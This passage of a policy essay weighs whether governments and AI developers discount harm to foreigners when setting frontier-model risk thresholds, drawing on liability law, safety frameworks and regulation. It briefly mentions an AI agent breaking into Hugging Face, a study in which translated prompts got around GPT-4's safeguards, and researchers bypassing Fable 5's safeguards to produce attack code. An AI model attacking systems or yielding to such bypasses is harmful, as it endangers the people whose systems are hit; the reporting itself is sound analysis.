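Perhaps the home state does nothing wrong by waiting until 10.8%. Its voters elected it and its taxpayers fund it, and other countries have their own governments. Hardly anyone objects when a government builds schools for its own citizens before foreigners. It isn't obvious why a government that may give less weight to foreigners' education must give full weight to the risks they face.

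The usual reply is that failing to help people is different from harming them. Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, recalls William Godwin's example of a burning house from which you can save either your mother or a great public benefactor. Godwin would have saved the benefactor, and few people since have agreed with him. But even a devoted son may not set fire to the benefactor's house to keep his mother warm. Approving a risky model for the sake of profits at home is somewhat similar, because it exposes people abroad to harm rather than just failing to help them.

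Goodin argues from the law, which he takes as a rough guide to settled moral principles. A state owes its own citizens protection and a basic minimum of necessities that, without a treaty, it doesn't owe to foreigners abroad. In other respects, though, it must treat foreigners better than its own people. It may let a factory's fumes damage its own citizens' property, but not if the fumes cross a border, and it may not divert an international river in a way that disadvantages people downstream in another country. American law at the time capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. Goodin argues that if an accident at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread pollution to Canada, the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover under international law.

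These legal rules may not show what morality requires. Goodin admits that law and morality correspond imperfectly, and states may have accepted the rules to avoid quarrels with their neighbours rather than because they thought them just. Still, philosophers who start from other premises have reached a similar position. According to a Carnegie Council review of his work on world poverty, Thomas Pogge holds that duties not to harm others apply universally and are stronger than duties to aid them.

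If this is right, a single weight a misrepresents what a government owes to foreigners, because the government should count harm abroad in full but may discount benefits abroad. Suppose the home state in the example gives full weight to foreign harm and none to foreign benefit. Its threshold is then 0.6/(0.6 + 99), or about 0.6%, below the global optimum of 1%. So the common-sense view, taken literally, makes the home state slightly too strict, whereas before it was much too lenient.

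Defenders of national partiality can reasonably reply that imposing a risk isn't the same as causing harm, and that people impose small risks on foreigners all the time. Any airliner that crosses a border might crash on someone, yet few people think the airline needs the consent of everyone below. But countries impose this risk on each other more or less mutually, and the people below can also fly. AI models meet these conditions only in part. In the example, 40% of the benefit goes abroad, but so does 95% of the harm, and the foreigners who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed.

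It also matters that the harm often needs a criminal. A government that clears a model hasn't attacked anybody, and we don't usually blame a state for every crime that foreigners commit with its exports. This seems to me the best of the objections, 

though it has little force when the developer's own agents do the damage, as in the Medicare case. Even for misuse it isn't decisive, since the state in Goodin's example doesn't emit the fumes either. It only allows the factory to do so.

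Partiality towards compatriots also needs a justification. Singer (2004) argues that strong feelings in its favour aren't enough, because people have had equally strong feelings in favour of their own race. He would accept special duties to fellow citizens only if they have an impartial justification. Goodin offers one by treating these duties as a way to divide up duties that everyone has to everyone. For example, the world's children are more likely to get schools if each government looks after the children in its own country. On Goodin's account, special duties to compatriots can give way to more general considerations.

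Leaving each government to look after its own citizens works for schools, which Kenya's government can build, but it works badly for frontier models, because Kenya's government can't regulate a developer in San Francisco. If the American government leaves Kenyans' safety to Kenya, nobody with the power to withhold the model is looking after them. The impartial case for partiality is therefore weakest where one state controls a risk that falls mainly on others. A government may still give some priority to its own citizens, for instance by helping its own hospitals with their defences first, but it is hard to justify ignoring 95% of the harm on those grounds.

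The global optimum also reflects a moral view. It adds up costs and benefits without regard to who gets them, so it would accept many deaths in a poor country for a large enough gain in a rich one. Koessler and colleagues observe that any criterion for acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, though people rarely state it, and that risk thresholds lean towards general welfare. They add that thresholds can be designed to include other principles. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. A country that gets 3% of the harm and 1% of the benefit could reasonably ask the home state for similar protection, or for compensation, even if that state had set its threshold at exactly 1%.

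## Why developers give less weight to harm abroad

The calculation so far has treated a government as the decision-maker, but the developer decides first. If a model shuts down a hospital in Ohio, the United States loses that hospital's work, but the developer loses nothing unless somebody makes it pay, for instance by suing it, fining it or taking their business to a rival. Some of the harm to other people, wherever they live, therefore never costs the developer anything. This is the outsider discount. The foreign discount is the further reduction when those people live abroad and have fewer ways to make the developer pay.

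An example with invented numbers illustrates how the two combine. As before, a false negative costs 99, a false positive costs 1, and 5% of the harm occurs at home. Half the cost of a false positive is assumed to be the developer's own lost profit. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would designate a model at a 0.5% chance of danger. If it expected to pay for only 10% of the damage, wherever it occurred, its threshold would be 4.8%. If it expected to pay for 10% of the damage at home and 1% abroad, its threshold would be about 26%. With the same expectations but 36% of the harm at home, its threshold would be about 11%.

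### Harm to outsiders anywhere

In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks Hugging Face would struggle to win a case against OpenAI over the break-in. Weil points out that OpenAI had identified itself, had publicly described how it weakened the models' safeguards for the test, and could afford to pay, which should have made the case easy. If an employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had trained that employee. But an AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI itself was careless. To do that, it would have to show what reasonable care is in a field where developers can't verify whether their own models are aligned, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

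Weil is arguing for a change in the law, and other lawyers are less pessimistic. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that legal experts think liability is clear in some cases, though courts have not fully tested how existing law applies.

A developer also can't pay more in damages than it is worth. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay. If a model caused a pandemic on that scale, American claims alone would bankrupt its developer, and foreign claims would add nothing to its loss. The foreign discount on lawsuits therefore matters mainly for harms that a company could pay for, such as a wave of fraud or a few days without a payment system.

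### Suing from another country

In 1976 a charter plane crashed in the Scottish Highlands, killing the pilot and five passengers. Their families' representative sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, where, unlike in Scotland, she could win without proving carelessness. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court approved the dismissal of the case in favour of a Scottish court under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets judges decline a case that a court elsewhere could hear more conveniently. The Court held that less favourable law abroad is usually no reason to keep a case, and that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American's. It also judged that any extra deterrence of careless manufacturers from a trial in America would probably be insignificant.

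California's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), which matters more for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco. A Californian company made heart valves that failed in Norwegian and Swedish patients. The court let the case go to Scandinavia, partly because lawsuits by Californian patients would deter the company well enough. That reasoning works for a product that also injures many Californians, but not when nearly all the victims are abroad, as in the Medicare case.

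When an American court dismisses a case in favor of a foreign court, the dismissal often ends the case. In 1987, the law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers about cases dismissed this way and found that fewer than 4% had reached trial abroad. The parties had settled or abandoned most of the others.

The best-known example is the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, when a pesticide plant in the Indian city leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. India's government sued Union Carbide in New York on the victims' behalf and argued that its own courts weren't equipped for such a case. The judge dismissed the case in 1986 and wrote that keeping it would be an example of imperialism. In 1989 Union Carbide settled in India for $470 million, about a seventh of the $3.3 billion the government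 had claimed. More than half a million people eventually received compensation, so the settlement came to an average of less than $1,000 each.

India's government accepted the settlement and its Supreme Court approved it, so the American judge isn't solely to blame for that figure. But India would probably have had a stronger bargaining position if the case could have gone to an American jury. An AI case might fare better than Bhopal did, because the records and engineers would be in California rather than at a plant abroad. But Piper's designs were in America too, and the Scottish families' case was still dismissed.

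Foreign victims who rely on an American statute must also overcome the presumption that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians sued the oil company Shell, accusing it of helping Nigeria's military attack protesters. They relied on a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring claims for certain violations of international law, but the Supreme Court threw the case out because the relevant conduct had happened abroad. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), six Malians said that traffickers had enslaved them as children on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. They sued two companies that bought the cocoa, arguing that the companies had made the important decisions in the United States. The Court held that ordinary corporate decision-making there wasn't enough for the suit to proceed.

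*Nestlé* is probably less of an obstacle for AI victims than *Piper*, even though a decision to release a model is, like the conduct in *Nestlé*, a corporate decision made in the United States. A hospital in Nairobi would more likely sue for negligence under state law than under the Alien Tort Statute, and it could argue that the developer itself built and ran the harmful system in California.

The hospital could instead sue in Kenya. But if the developer has no property there to seize, even a hospital that won honestly would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. American courts enforce many foreign awards of damages, but generally not foreign fines, and they can refuse if the foreign trial was unfair or the winner used fraud. Ecuadorian villagers won $9.5 billion from Chevron over oil pollution but could not collect it in the United States, where a judge found in 2014 that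 their lawyers had won by fraud, including bribery.

### Cases that foreigners won

British courts have been more willing to hear claims about harm abroad. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers said a copper mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court let them sue both the mine's operator and its London parent company in England. Zambia was the natural place for the trial, but the villagers couldn't afford lawyers, and Zambian lawyers couldn't take the case on a no-win, no-fee basis. In *Okpabi v. Shell* (2021), the same court let two Nigerian communities pursue claims over oil spills.

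In *Vedanta*, the court held that a parent company may owe a duty to outsiders if its published documents present it as supervising its subsidiary's conduct. By the same logic, lawyers could quote an AI developer's safety framework as evidence that the developer had taken responsibility for people outside the company.

These decisions settled only whether and where the victims could sue. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and the Nigerian claims, which began in 2015, were still waiting for a full trial a decade later. When both groups sued, European Union rules also prevented English judges from refusing to hear a case against an English company on the ground that another country was more convenient. Since Brexit, judges can do that again. The route may be most useful against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

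American courts can apply American law to foreign companies when the victims are American. In *Pakootas v. Teck*, members of the Colville Tribes in Washington State sued a Canadian company whose smelter, ten miles north of the border, had dumped millions of tons of waste into the Columbia River. A federal appeals court held that applying the American clean-up law didn't regulate conduct in Canada, because the pollution had ended up in the United States. The Supreme Court declined to hear Teck's appeal in 2019.

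Together, *Pakootas* and *Kiobel* leave Americans better protected against foreign companies than foreigners are against American ones. Kenyan judges could follow the reasoning in *Pakootas* and apply Kenyan law to a Californian developer. But Teck did business in the United States and had good reason to obey American courts, while a developer with no office or large customers in Kenya might ignore a Kenyan judgment.

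### Regulators, customers, reputation and staff

A foreign regulator has power over a developer that wants to sell in its country. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. A developer could more easily give up sales in Malawi than in Italy, so the weight developers give to foreign harm varies by country. Developers may even have to take some harms in the European Union more seriously than the same harms in an American state with no AI law of its own.

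Foreign customers can also put pressure on a developer by cancelling their subscriptions, but many victims aren't customers. When a fraudster uses a model to steal a pensioner's savings, she has no subscription to cancel. The fraudster and the companies that find the model useful and haven't been harmed do have subscriptions, but they have little reason to cancel them.

Some direct evidence suggests that reputational damage depends on where the victims are. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied American television news about some 5,000 natural disasters and found that a disaster in Africa had to kill roughly 40 times as many people as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage. AI may be more newsworthy than drought, at least for now. OpenAI's late notice to Australia became an international story, but Australia is a rich, English-speaking ally, and the same breach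 in Laos might have received much less coverage.

Staff pressure is the most promising of these because employees can object to harm that doesn't affect them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, even though most of the people at risk from American drones were foreigners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives employees some means to act. At least 200 of them must receive its unredacted risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. But many employees own shares in their company, and staff pressure doesn't always last. In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

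### What the safety frameworks count as harm

The developers' written policies do not give less weight to harm abroad. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is not limited by nationality. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident anywhere in the world. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean such things as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and, for new biological weapons, events at least as bad as Covid-19. It also aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their harms "from the perspective of the world at large", which is close to a promise to use the global optimum. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, gives no figure for severe harm but calls the safety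 of frontier models "a global public good".

| Framework | Harm that counts | Governments or officials mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The United States "and its partners" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in one incident | The United States, the European Commission and "other government agencies" |
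| Anthropic | Existential or global; Covid-19 scale for new biological weapons | "Policymakers" |
| Google | "Severe", without a figure | "Appropriate government authorities" |

Measuring harm in dollars favours rich countries, even if nobody intended it to. An attack that wiped out a year of Kenya's economic output, somewhat over $100 billion, wouldn't reach the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though it would surely kill enough people to qualify anyway. But a purely financial attack could ruin a small country without meeting the definition, while the same proportional damage to the United States would exceed the dollar threshold many times over.

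OpenAI's two lists of governments may also show what regulation can achieve. The European Commission appears only in the document that OpenAI wrote partly because European law required it. This is only weak evidence, because the two documents have different purposes, but it is what one would expect if developers listen to the foreign governments that can make demands of them.

Developers' promises about warnings are weaker than their definitions of harm. After an incident, OpenAI considers whether it has a legal duty to report it and whether any other outreach is "advisable". Google "aims" to share information with the authorities when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but doesn't say which country's. Anthropic promises to advise policymakers on detecting new biological threats and urges countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, but has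 no clause about warning a country harmed by one of its models. A country without its own reporting law therefore depends largely on the company's goodwill.

### Evidence from practice

No study has measured the foreign discount for AI directly. A good one might compare how quickly developers warn victims in different countries after similar incidents, but too few incidents are public. The two best-known cases are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. According to Weil, OpenAI identified its models as the attackers five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, while Australia didn't hear about the Medicare intrusion until 30 days after OpenAI discovered it. Hugging Face's disclosure could also explain the difference, since Australia didn't know there was anything to ask about.

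Safeguards can also be weaker in languages other than English. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79% of them in at least one of those languages, compared with about 1% in English. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but researchers were slow to take up the problem. In a 2025 review of nearly 300 papers on language model safety, Yong and other colleagues found that English received more attention than other languages, including widely spoken ones, and that the gap was growing.

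A group of government AI institutes led by Singapore's published the results of a more recent test in January 2026. The group gave two models with downloadable weights more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers both varied with the language and the type of harm, so a developer who relies on automatic grading could miss a failure in Telugu that it would catch in English. Neither model was among the strongest of its time, so the results may not apply to Claude or Astra. The frameworks from Anthropic and Google do not require tests in more than one language, and neither does OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

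The safety gap in Zulu is more likely due to a scarcity of good training data and testers than to developers caring less about Zulu speakers. A would-be terrorist in Texas can use a translation program, so even a developer that cared only about Americans would want to close the gap for biological weapons. A gap is better evidence that developers give less weight to harm abroad when the harm stays within the language, as with a scam that works only on Swahili speakers, because the developer then has much less to lose by leaving it open.

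### One model for all markets

Developers can reasonably reply that they mostly sell the same model everywhere. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that a Meta executive told a British parliamentary committee that the company doesn't build separate models for different countries. A Microsoft executive told the same committee that advanced AI is "transnational by design". If OpenAI blocks questions about pathogens because it fears an attack on New York, it also protects Nairobi without extra work.

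Safeguards that a developer builds into a model for its home country can also protect people abroad if the same model is released there. This works well for dangers that the home country shares, but it does little for harms that occur mainly abroad, because there may be no domestic victims whose lawsuits would give the developer a financial reason to add the safeguard. If the developer sets its danger threshold by the damage it expects to pay for, that threshold applies abroad too. A company can still treat countries differently in when it releases the model, how it monitors abuse and whom it warns. In 2024, Meta withheld its new image-capable models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about regulation there.

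A developer that earns much of its revenue abroad has a reason to treat foreign customers well, but also a reason to release a model sooner. A dollar of revenue from Japan is worth as much to the company as a dollar from Ohio, but the company is less likely to have to pay for damage in Japan than for damage in Ohio.

A developer's stated mission could still lead it to give weight to harm abroad. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and many people there surely mean it. A sincere executive could give foreigners full weight even if no court or customer required it. But competition makes this expensive, and a foreigner who thinks OpenAI has neglected its mission has no obvious way to enforce it. The officials best placed to hold OpenAI's nonprofit parent to its charitable purpose are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who answer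 to American voters.

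## Whose harm national rules and regulators count

If developers give too little weight to victims abroad, a government could correct this with rules that count every victim. A few rules do so, at least in their wording. Others protect only people in the country that adopted them, or don't specify whose losses count.

### American state laws

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition doesn't mention Californians or Americans, so deaths abroad count as much as deaths in California.

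New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists three ways a model could cause such an incident: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but this restriction doesn't limit whose deaths count.

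Both states leave capability thresholds to large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must define them, publish them in a safety framework and follow that framework. The thresholds have to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, so a developer that ignored deaths abroad when setting its thresholds would probably be misapplying the law.

Both laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. This matters more to foreigners than to Americans, because the people American soldiers and spies lawfully target mostly live abroad. If a model picked the wrong building in an otherwise lawful airstrike, the deaths might not count under either law.

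New York probably wouldn't have required a report on the Medicare breach either, since nobody died and the loss was far below $1 billion. For the same reasons, it wouldn't have required one if the breach had been at a hospital in Buffalo. Most of the known cross-border harm from AI is too small to meet these laws' thresholds, wherever the victims are.

### The European Union

It is harder to tell whose harm the European Union's AI Act counts. Article 1 says that the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, "having a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

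Under the European Union's AI Act, whether a death in Kenya counts depends on whether the risk itself or the model's capabilities must have an impact on the European market. If it is the risk, harm in Kenya counts only when it also disrupts Europe. A pandemic would easily qualify, but a wave of fraud against Swahili speakers would not. *Systemic risk* (Sayssa, 2025) applies the requirement to the model's capabilities instead. On that reading, the market test only determines which models the law covers, and the developer of a model popular in Europe would also have to consider the danger to Kenyans. *Recital 110*, which explains the Act's purpose, lists examples such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, with no requirement about where they happen. This supports the wider reading, while Article 1 supports the narrower one.

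The ambiguity matters less for deciding which models get the heavier duties, because regulators can apply the Act's compute test without counting victims. It matters more when developers then decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must set their criteria for acceptable risk in advance and examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code uses the Act's definition of systemic risk, so it has the same ambiguity. Signatories must also report serious incidents, including deaths, to European authorities, but the Code doesn't require them to tell the government of the country where a death occurred.

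### The American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It is much more openly national, promising "an America First cybersecurity effort" that will enhance both national security and "global AI dominance". It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States among those who should get help with their defences, but never mentions harm in other countries.

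The order creates a threshold for cyberattack capability, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold using a classified benchmark. Foreign governments have no right to see the benchmark or comment on it. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. Those partners could include a hospital in Nairobi, but the order gives officials no reason to choose it.

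This doesn't prove that the threshold is too lenient, since a strict threshold meant to protect American banks would protect foreign banks too. Losses abroad would affect the threshold only if the director also weighed how bad a mistake would be, and outsiders can't check whether the director does because the process is classified.

One provision of the order may help foreigners directly. It tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into "any public or private information technology system", and the main American computer-crime statute covers some computers abroad when their use affects American commerce. But prosecution comes after the damage, and it doesn't punish a developer who set its threshold too high.

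### Testing institutes and China

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told the centre to test for capabilities that could threaten American national security, look for security flaws in adversaries' AI systems, and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The last task could conflict with the centre's role as a testing body. If Kenya proposed stricter rules because an American model had harmed Kenyans, the experts best able to confirm the danger would also have instructions to resist the rules.

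Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The government renamed it in February 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and on crime against British citizens. This narrower purpose may have done foreigners little harm. Britain is mostly exposed to risks from AI developed elsewhere, so the institute spends much of its time testing American models, and when a developer fixes a flaw the institute finds, customers everywhere get the fix. Neither institute can block a release or impose a threshold.

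China's nearest equivalent to a company safety framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross. The framework is voluntary, and it describes the dangers as threats to public safety and national security without saying whose.

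China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt developers who offer none there. A Chinese company that built a model only for Indonesian customers would not be covered. Indonesians may not lose much protection, since the rules are largely about political content, personal data and discrimination, but the exemption shows that the regulator is not responsible for harm abroad.

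| Rule or body | Trigger | Does harm abroad count? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, unless it comes from lawful federal activity | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | State attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Yes if it affects the EU market, otherwise unclear | European Commission |
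| EU Code of Practice | Risk levels that the developer defines | Unclear, for the same reason | European Commission, though signing is voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified threshold for cyber capability | Not mentioned | The NSA's director designates, but taking part is voluntary |
| CAISI (US) | Risks to American national security | Not part of the mandate | No power to enforce |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Serious risks, especially to national security | Possibly, but British security comes first | No power to enforce |
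| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | "Red lines" for severe risks | Not stated | Nobody |
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Not for services offered only abroad | Cyberspace Administration of China |

### Who has a say in the thresholds

A regulator or company can count foreign victims without asking their governments where the threshold should be. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, with input from "trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". They also said the thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements that those home governments have joined.

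The 20 companies are headquartered in only six countries: the United States, China, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. These countries have about a quarter of the world's people, nearly three-quarters of them in China. The passage names no role for any government in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Britain co-hosted the summit and is home to Google DeepMind, but the passage names no role for its government either, because DeepMind's parent company is American.

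The word "including" lets a company consult anyone it trusts, and some companies do. Britain's institute, for instance, helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release. But other governments can take part only if a company invites them. The reference to international agreements doesn't help them much, since it binds the company only to what its home government has already accepted.

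The affected states might also have useful information. Kenya's health ministry knows better than a developer in San Francisco how old its hospitals' software is and how long the hospitals could manage without it. A developer that doesn't ask the ministry may underestimate N, the harm from a false negative, even if it cares about Kenyans as much as about Californians.

### Neutral laws and partial officials

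Voters in California and New York elect the attorneys general who enforce those states' AI laws, and foreign victims can't vote for them. Foreign victims can't sue under the New York law either, because it gives nobody that right. Its penalties are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Anthropic took in roughly $3 million every 48 minutes in the first half of 2026.

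Officials also have discretion over warnings. A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident to the new state office within 72 hours, and the office may, but need not, pass the report to "other governmental entities". The rule for emergencies is more promising. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" within 24 hours, and the Act doesn't require that authority to be American. If the people in danger were in Nairobi, the obvious authority would be the Kenyan police.

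The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials, shows how enforcement can change while a law's wording stays the same. Much of the harm from such bribery falls on people abroad, yet American prosecutors enforced the law for decades and collected billions of dollars in penalties. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement, saying it damaged American competitiveness. When the Justice Department resumed it four months later, it told prosecutors to consider whether the bribery had deprived identifiable American companies of business. American agencies have similarly alternated between counting climate damage worldwide and counting only domestic damage.

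Officials will sometimes protect foreigners for a long time, but a new government can quickly end that protection. Enforcement of AI safety laws may last longer than enforcement of the bribery law because developers mostly sell the same model everywhere, so an attorney general who enforces them for New Yorkers' sake also protects Kenyans. Officials' preference for their own citizens matters more when they have to decide whether to spend a small budget on a danger that is mainly abroad.

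### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government's most forceful intervention so far treated foreigners mainly as a source of danger. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that a government order on 12 June suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

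The order was a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence for any such access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

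Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from China.

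The government made this decision quickly. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to. The decision was also very broad. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. It therefore applied equally to a nurse in Toronto and a Russian intelligence officer, but not to an American criminal.

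Banning foreigners from using a model differs from an ordinary designation because it changes b, the home state's share of the loss from a false positive. If the model is harmless, foreign users bear most of the loss from the ban, and the home state loses mainly profit. Suppose, for illustration, that the home state bears 25% of that loss and would suffer half of the damage if the model were dangerous. If a false negative is still 99 times as harmful as a false positive, the best threshold for the home state is 0.5%, compared with 1% for the world. A government that counts only its own country's losses can therefore be too strict about letting foreigners use models, even while it is too lenient about releasing them.

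The order may not reveal the government's priorities. Commerce had power over exports, but it's doubtful that any statute would have let it stop a release to Americans. It may have used the law it had, perhaps knowing that Anthropic would have to withdraw the models from everyone. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a "blunt tool" for the purpose.

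The way the government lifted the controls is better evidence of partiality. On 26 June it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the government's letter, which waived the licence requirement for the organisations on its list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Other partners, at home and abroad, had to wait. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled the models. Access returned the next day.

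Defenders abroad therefore waited about five days longer than the favoured American ones. This loss was modest, and there's no public evidence that anyone suffered an attack because of it. A longer ban could do serious harm. Such an order doesn't slow an attacker who uses another model, but it stops a foreign bank that relies on Mythos from looking for its own weak points. If the ban had lasted a year, the home state would have improved its own defences while leaving its allies easier to attack.

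The dispute also brought Anthropic closer to the American government. In its announcement, the company promised American officials expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for their research. It did not offer the same terms to any other government in that announcement, though it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination.

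### The politics of favouring residents

The simplest reason governments give more weight to harm at home than to harm abroad is that they answer to voters at home. If a government withholds a useful model, domestic companies and users complain at once, but if it prevents a disaster abroad, nobody at home notices. Voters give little credit for prevention even when they benefit from it themselves. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, and estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians are therefore unlikely to get credit for protecting people in other countries.

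Governments also get money from developers. Anthropic probably has little profit to tax yet, but its staff pay income tax on their wages and on much of their gains from company shares, at rates of up to 13.3% in California. California, which wrote one of the most impartial definitions of harm, therefore has a large financial interest in its AI companies doing well.

Rivalry with China makes these motives look respectable. Officials can say that a delay at home lets a less careful rival get ahead, which would be worse for everyone, including Kenyans. The argument is reasonable if the rival really is close and less careful. But officials in Beijing can argue the same way, and if both governments act on it, both will clear models that neither would have cleared without the rivalry. Rivalry also encourages a government to keep its best models from foreigners. When Commerce eased the controls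 on Mythos, its spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

Some foreign governments can put pressure on the United States. It needs its allies, for example to keep advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. The only company that makes the most advanced machines, ASML, is Dutch, and the Dutch government blocks their sale to China largely because Washington asked it to. An ally that had been badly harmed by an American model, or had lost access to one in an emergency, might be less helpful next time. China can retaliate more directly. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare-earth metals, some car factories had to pause production, and the United States soon relaxed some of its own export restrictions as part of a truce. Kenya and Laos have no comparable leverage over the United States.

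Trade gives the home state another reason to consider foreigners, since most of Claude's users are abroad and can look for another supplier. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report on the suspension published by Arvutimaailm, says that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to its effect on British customers and the question of technological sovereignty, and mentioned a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips. If more countries respond this way, American companies will lose sales and the American government will lose influence over which models the world uses.

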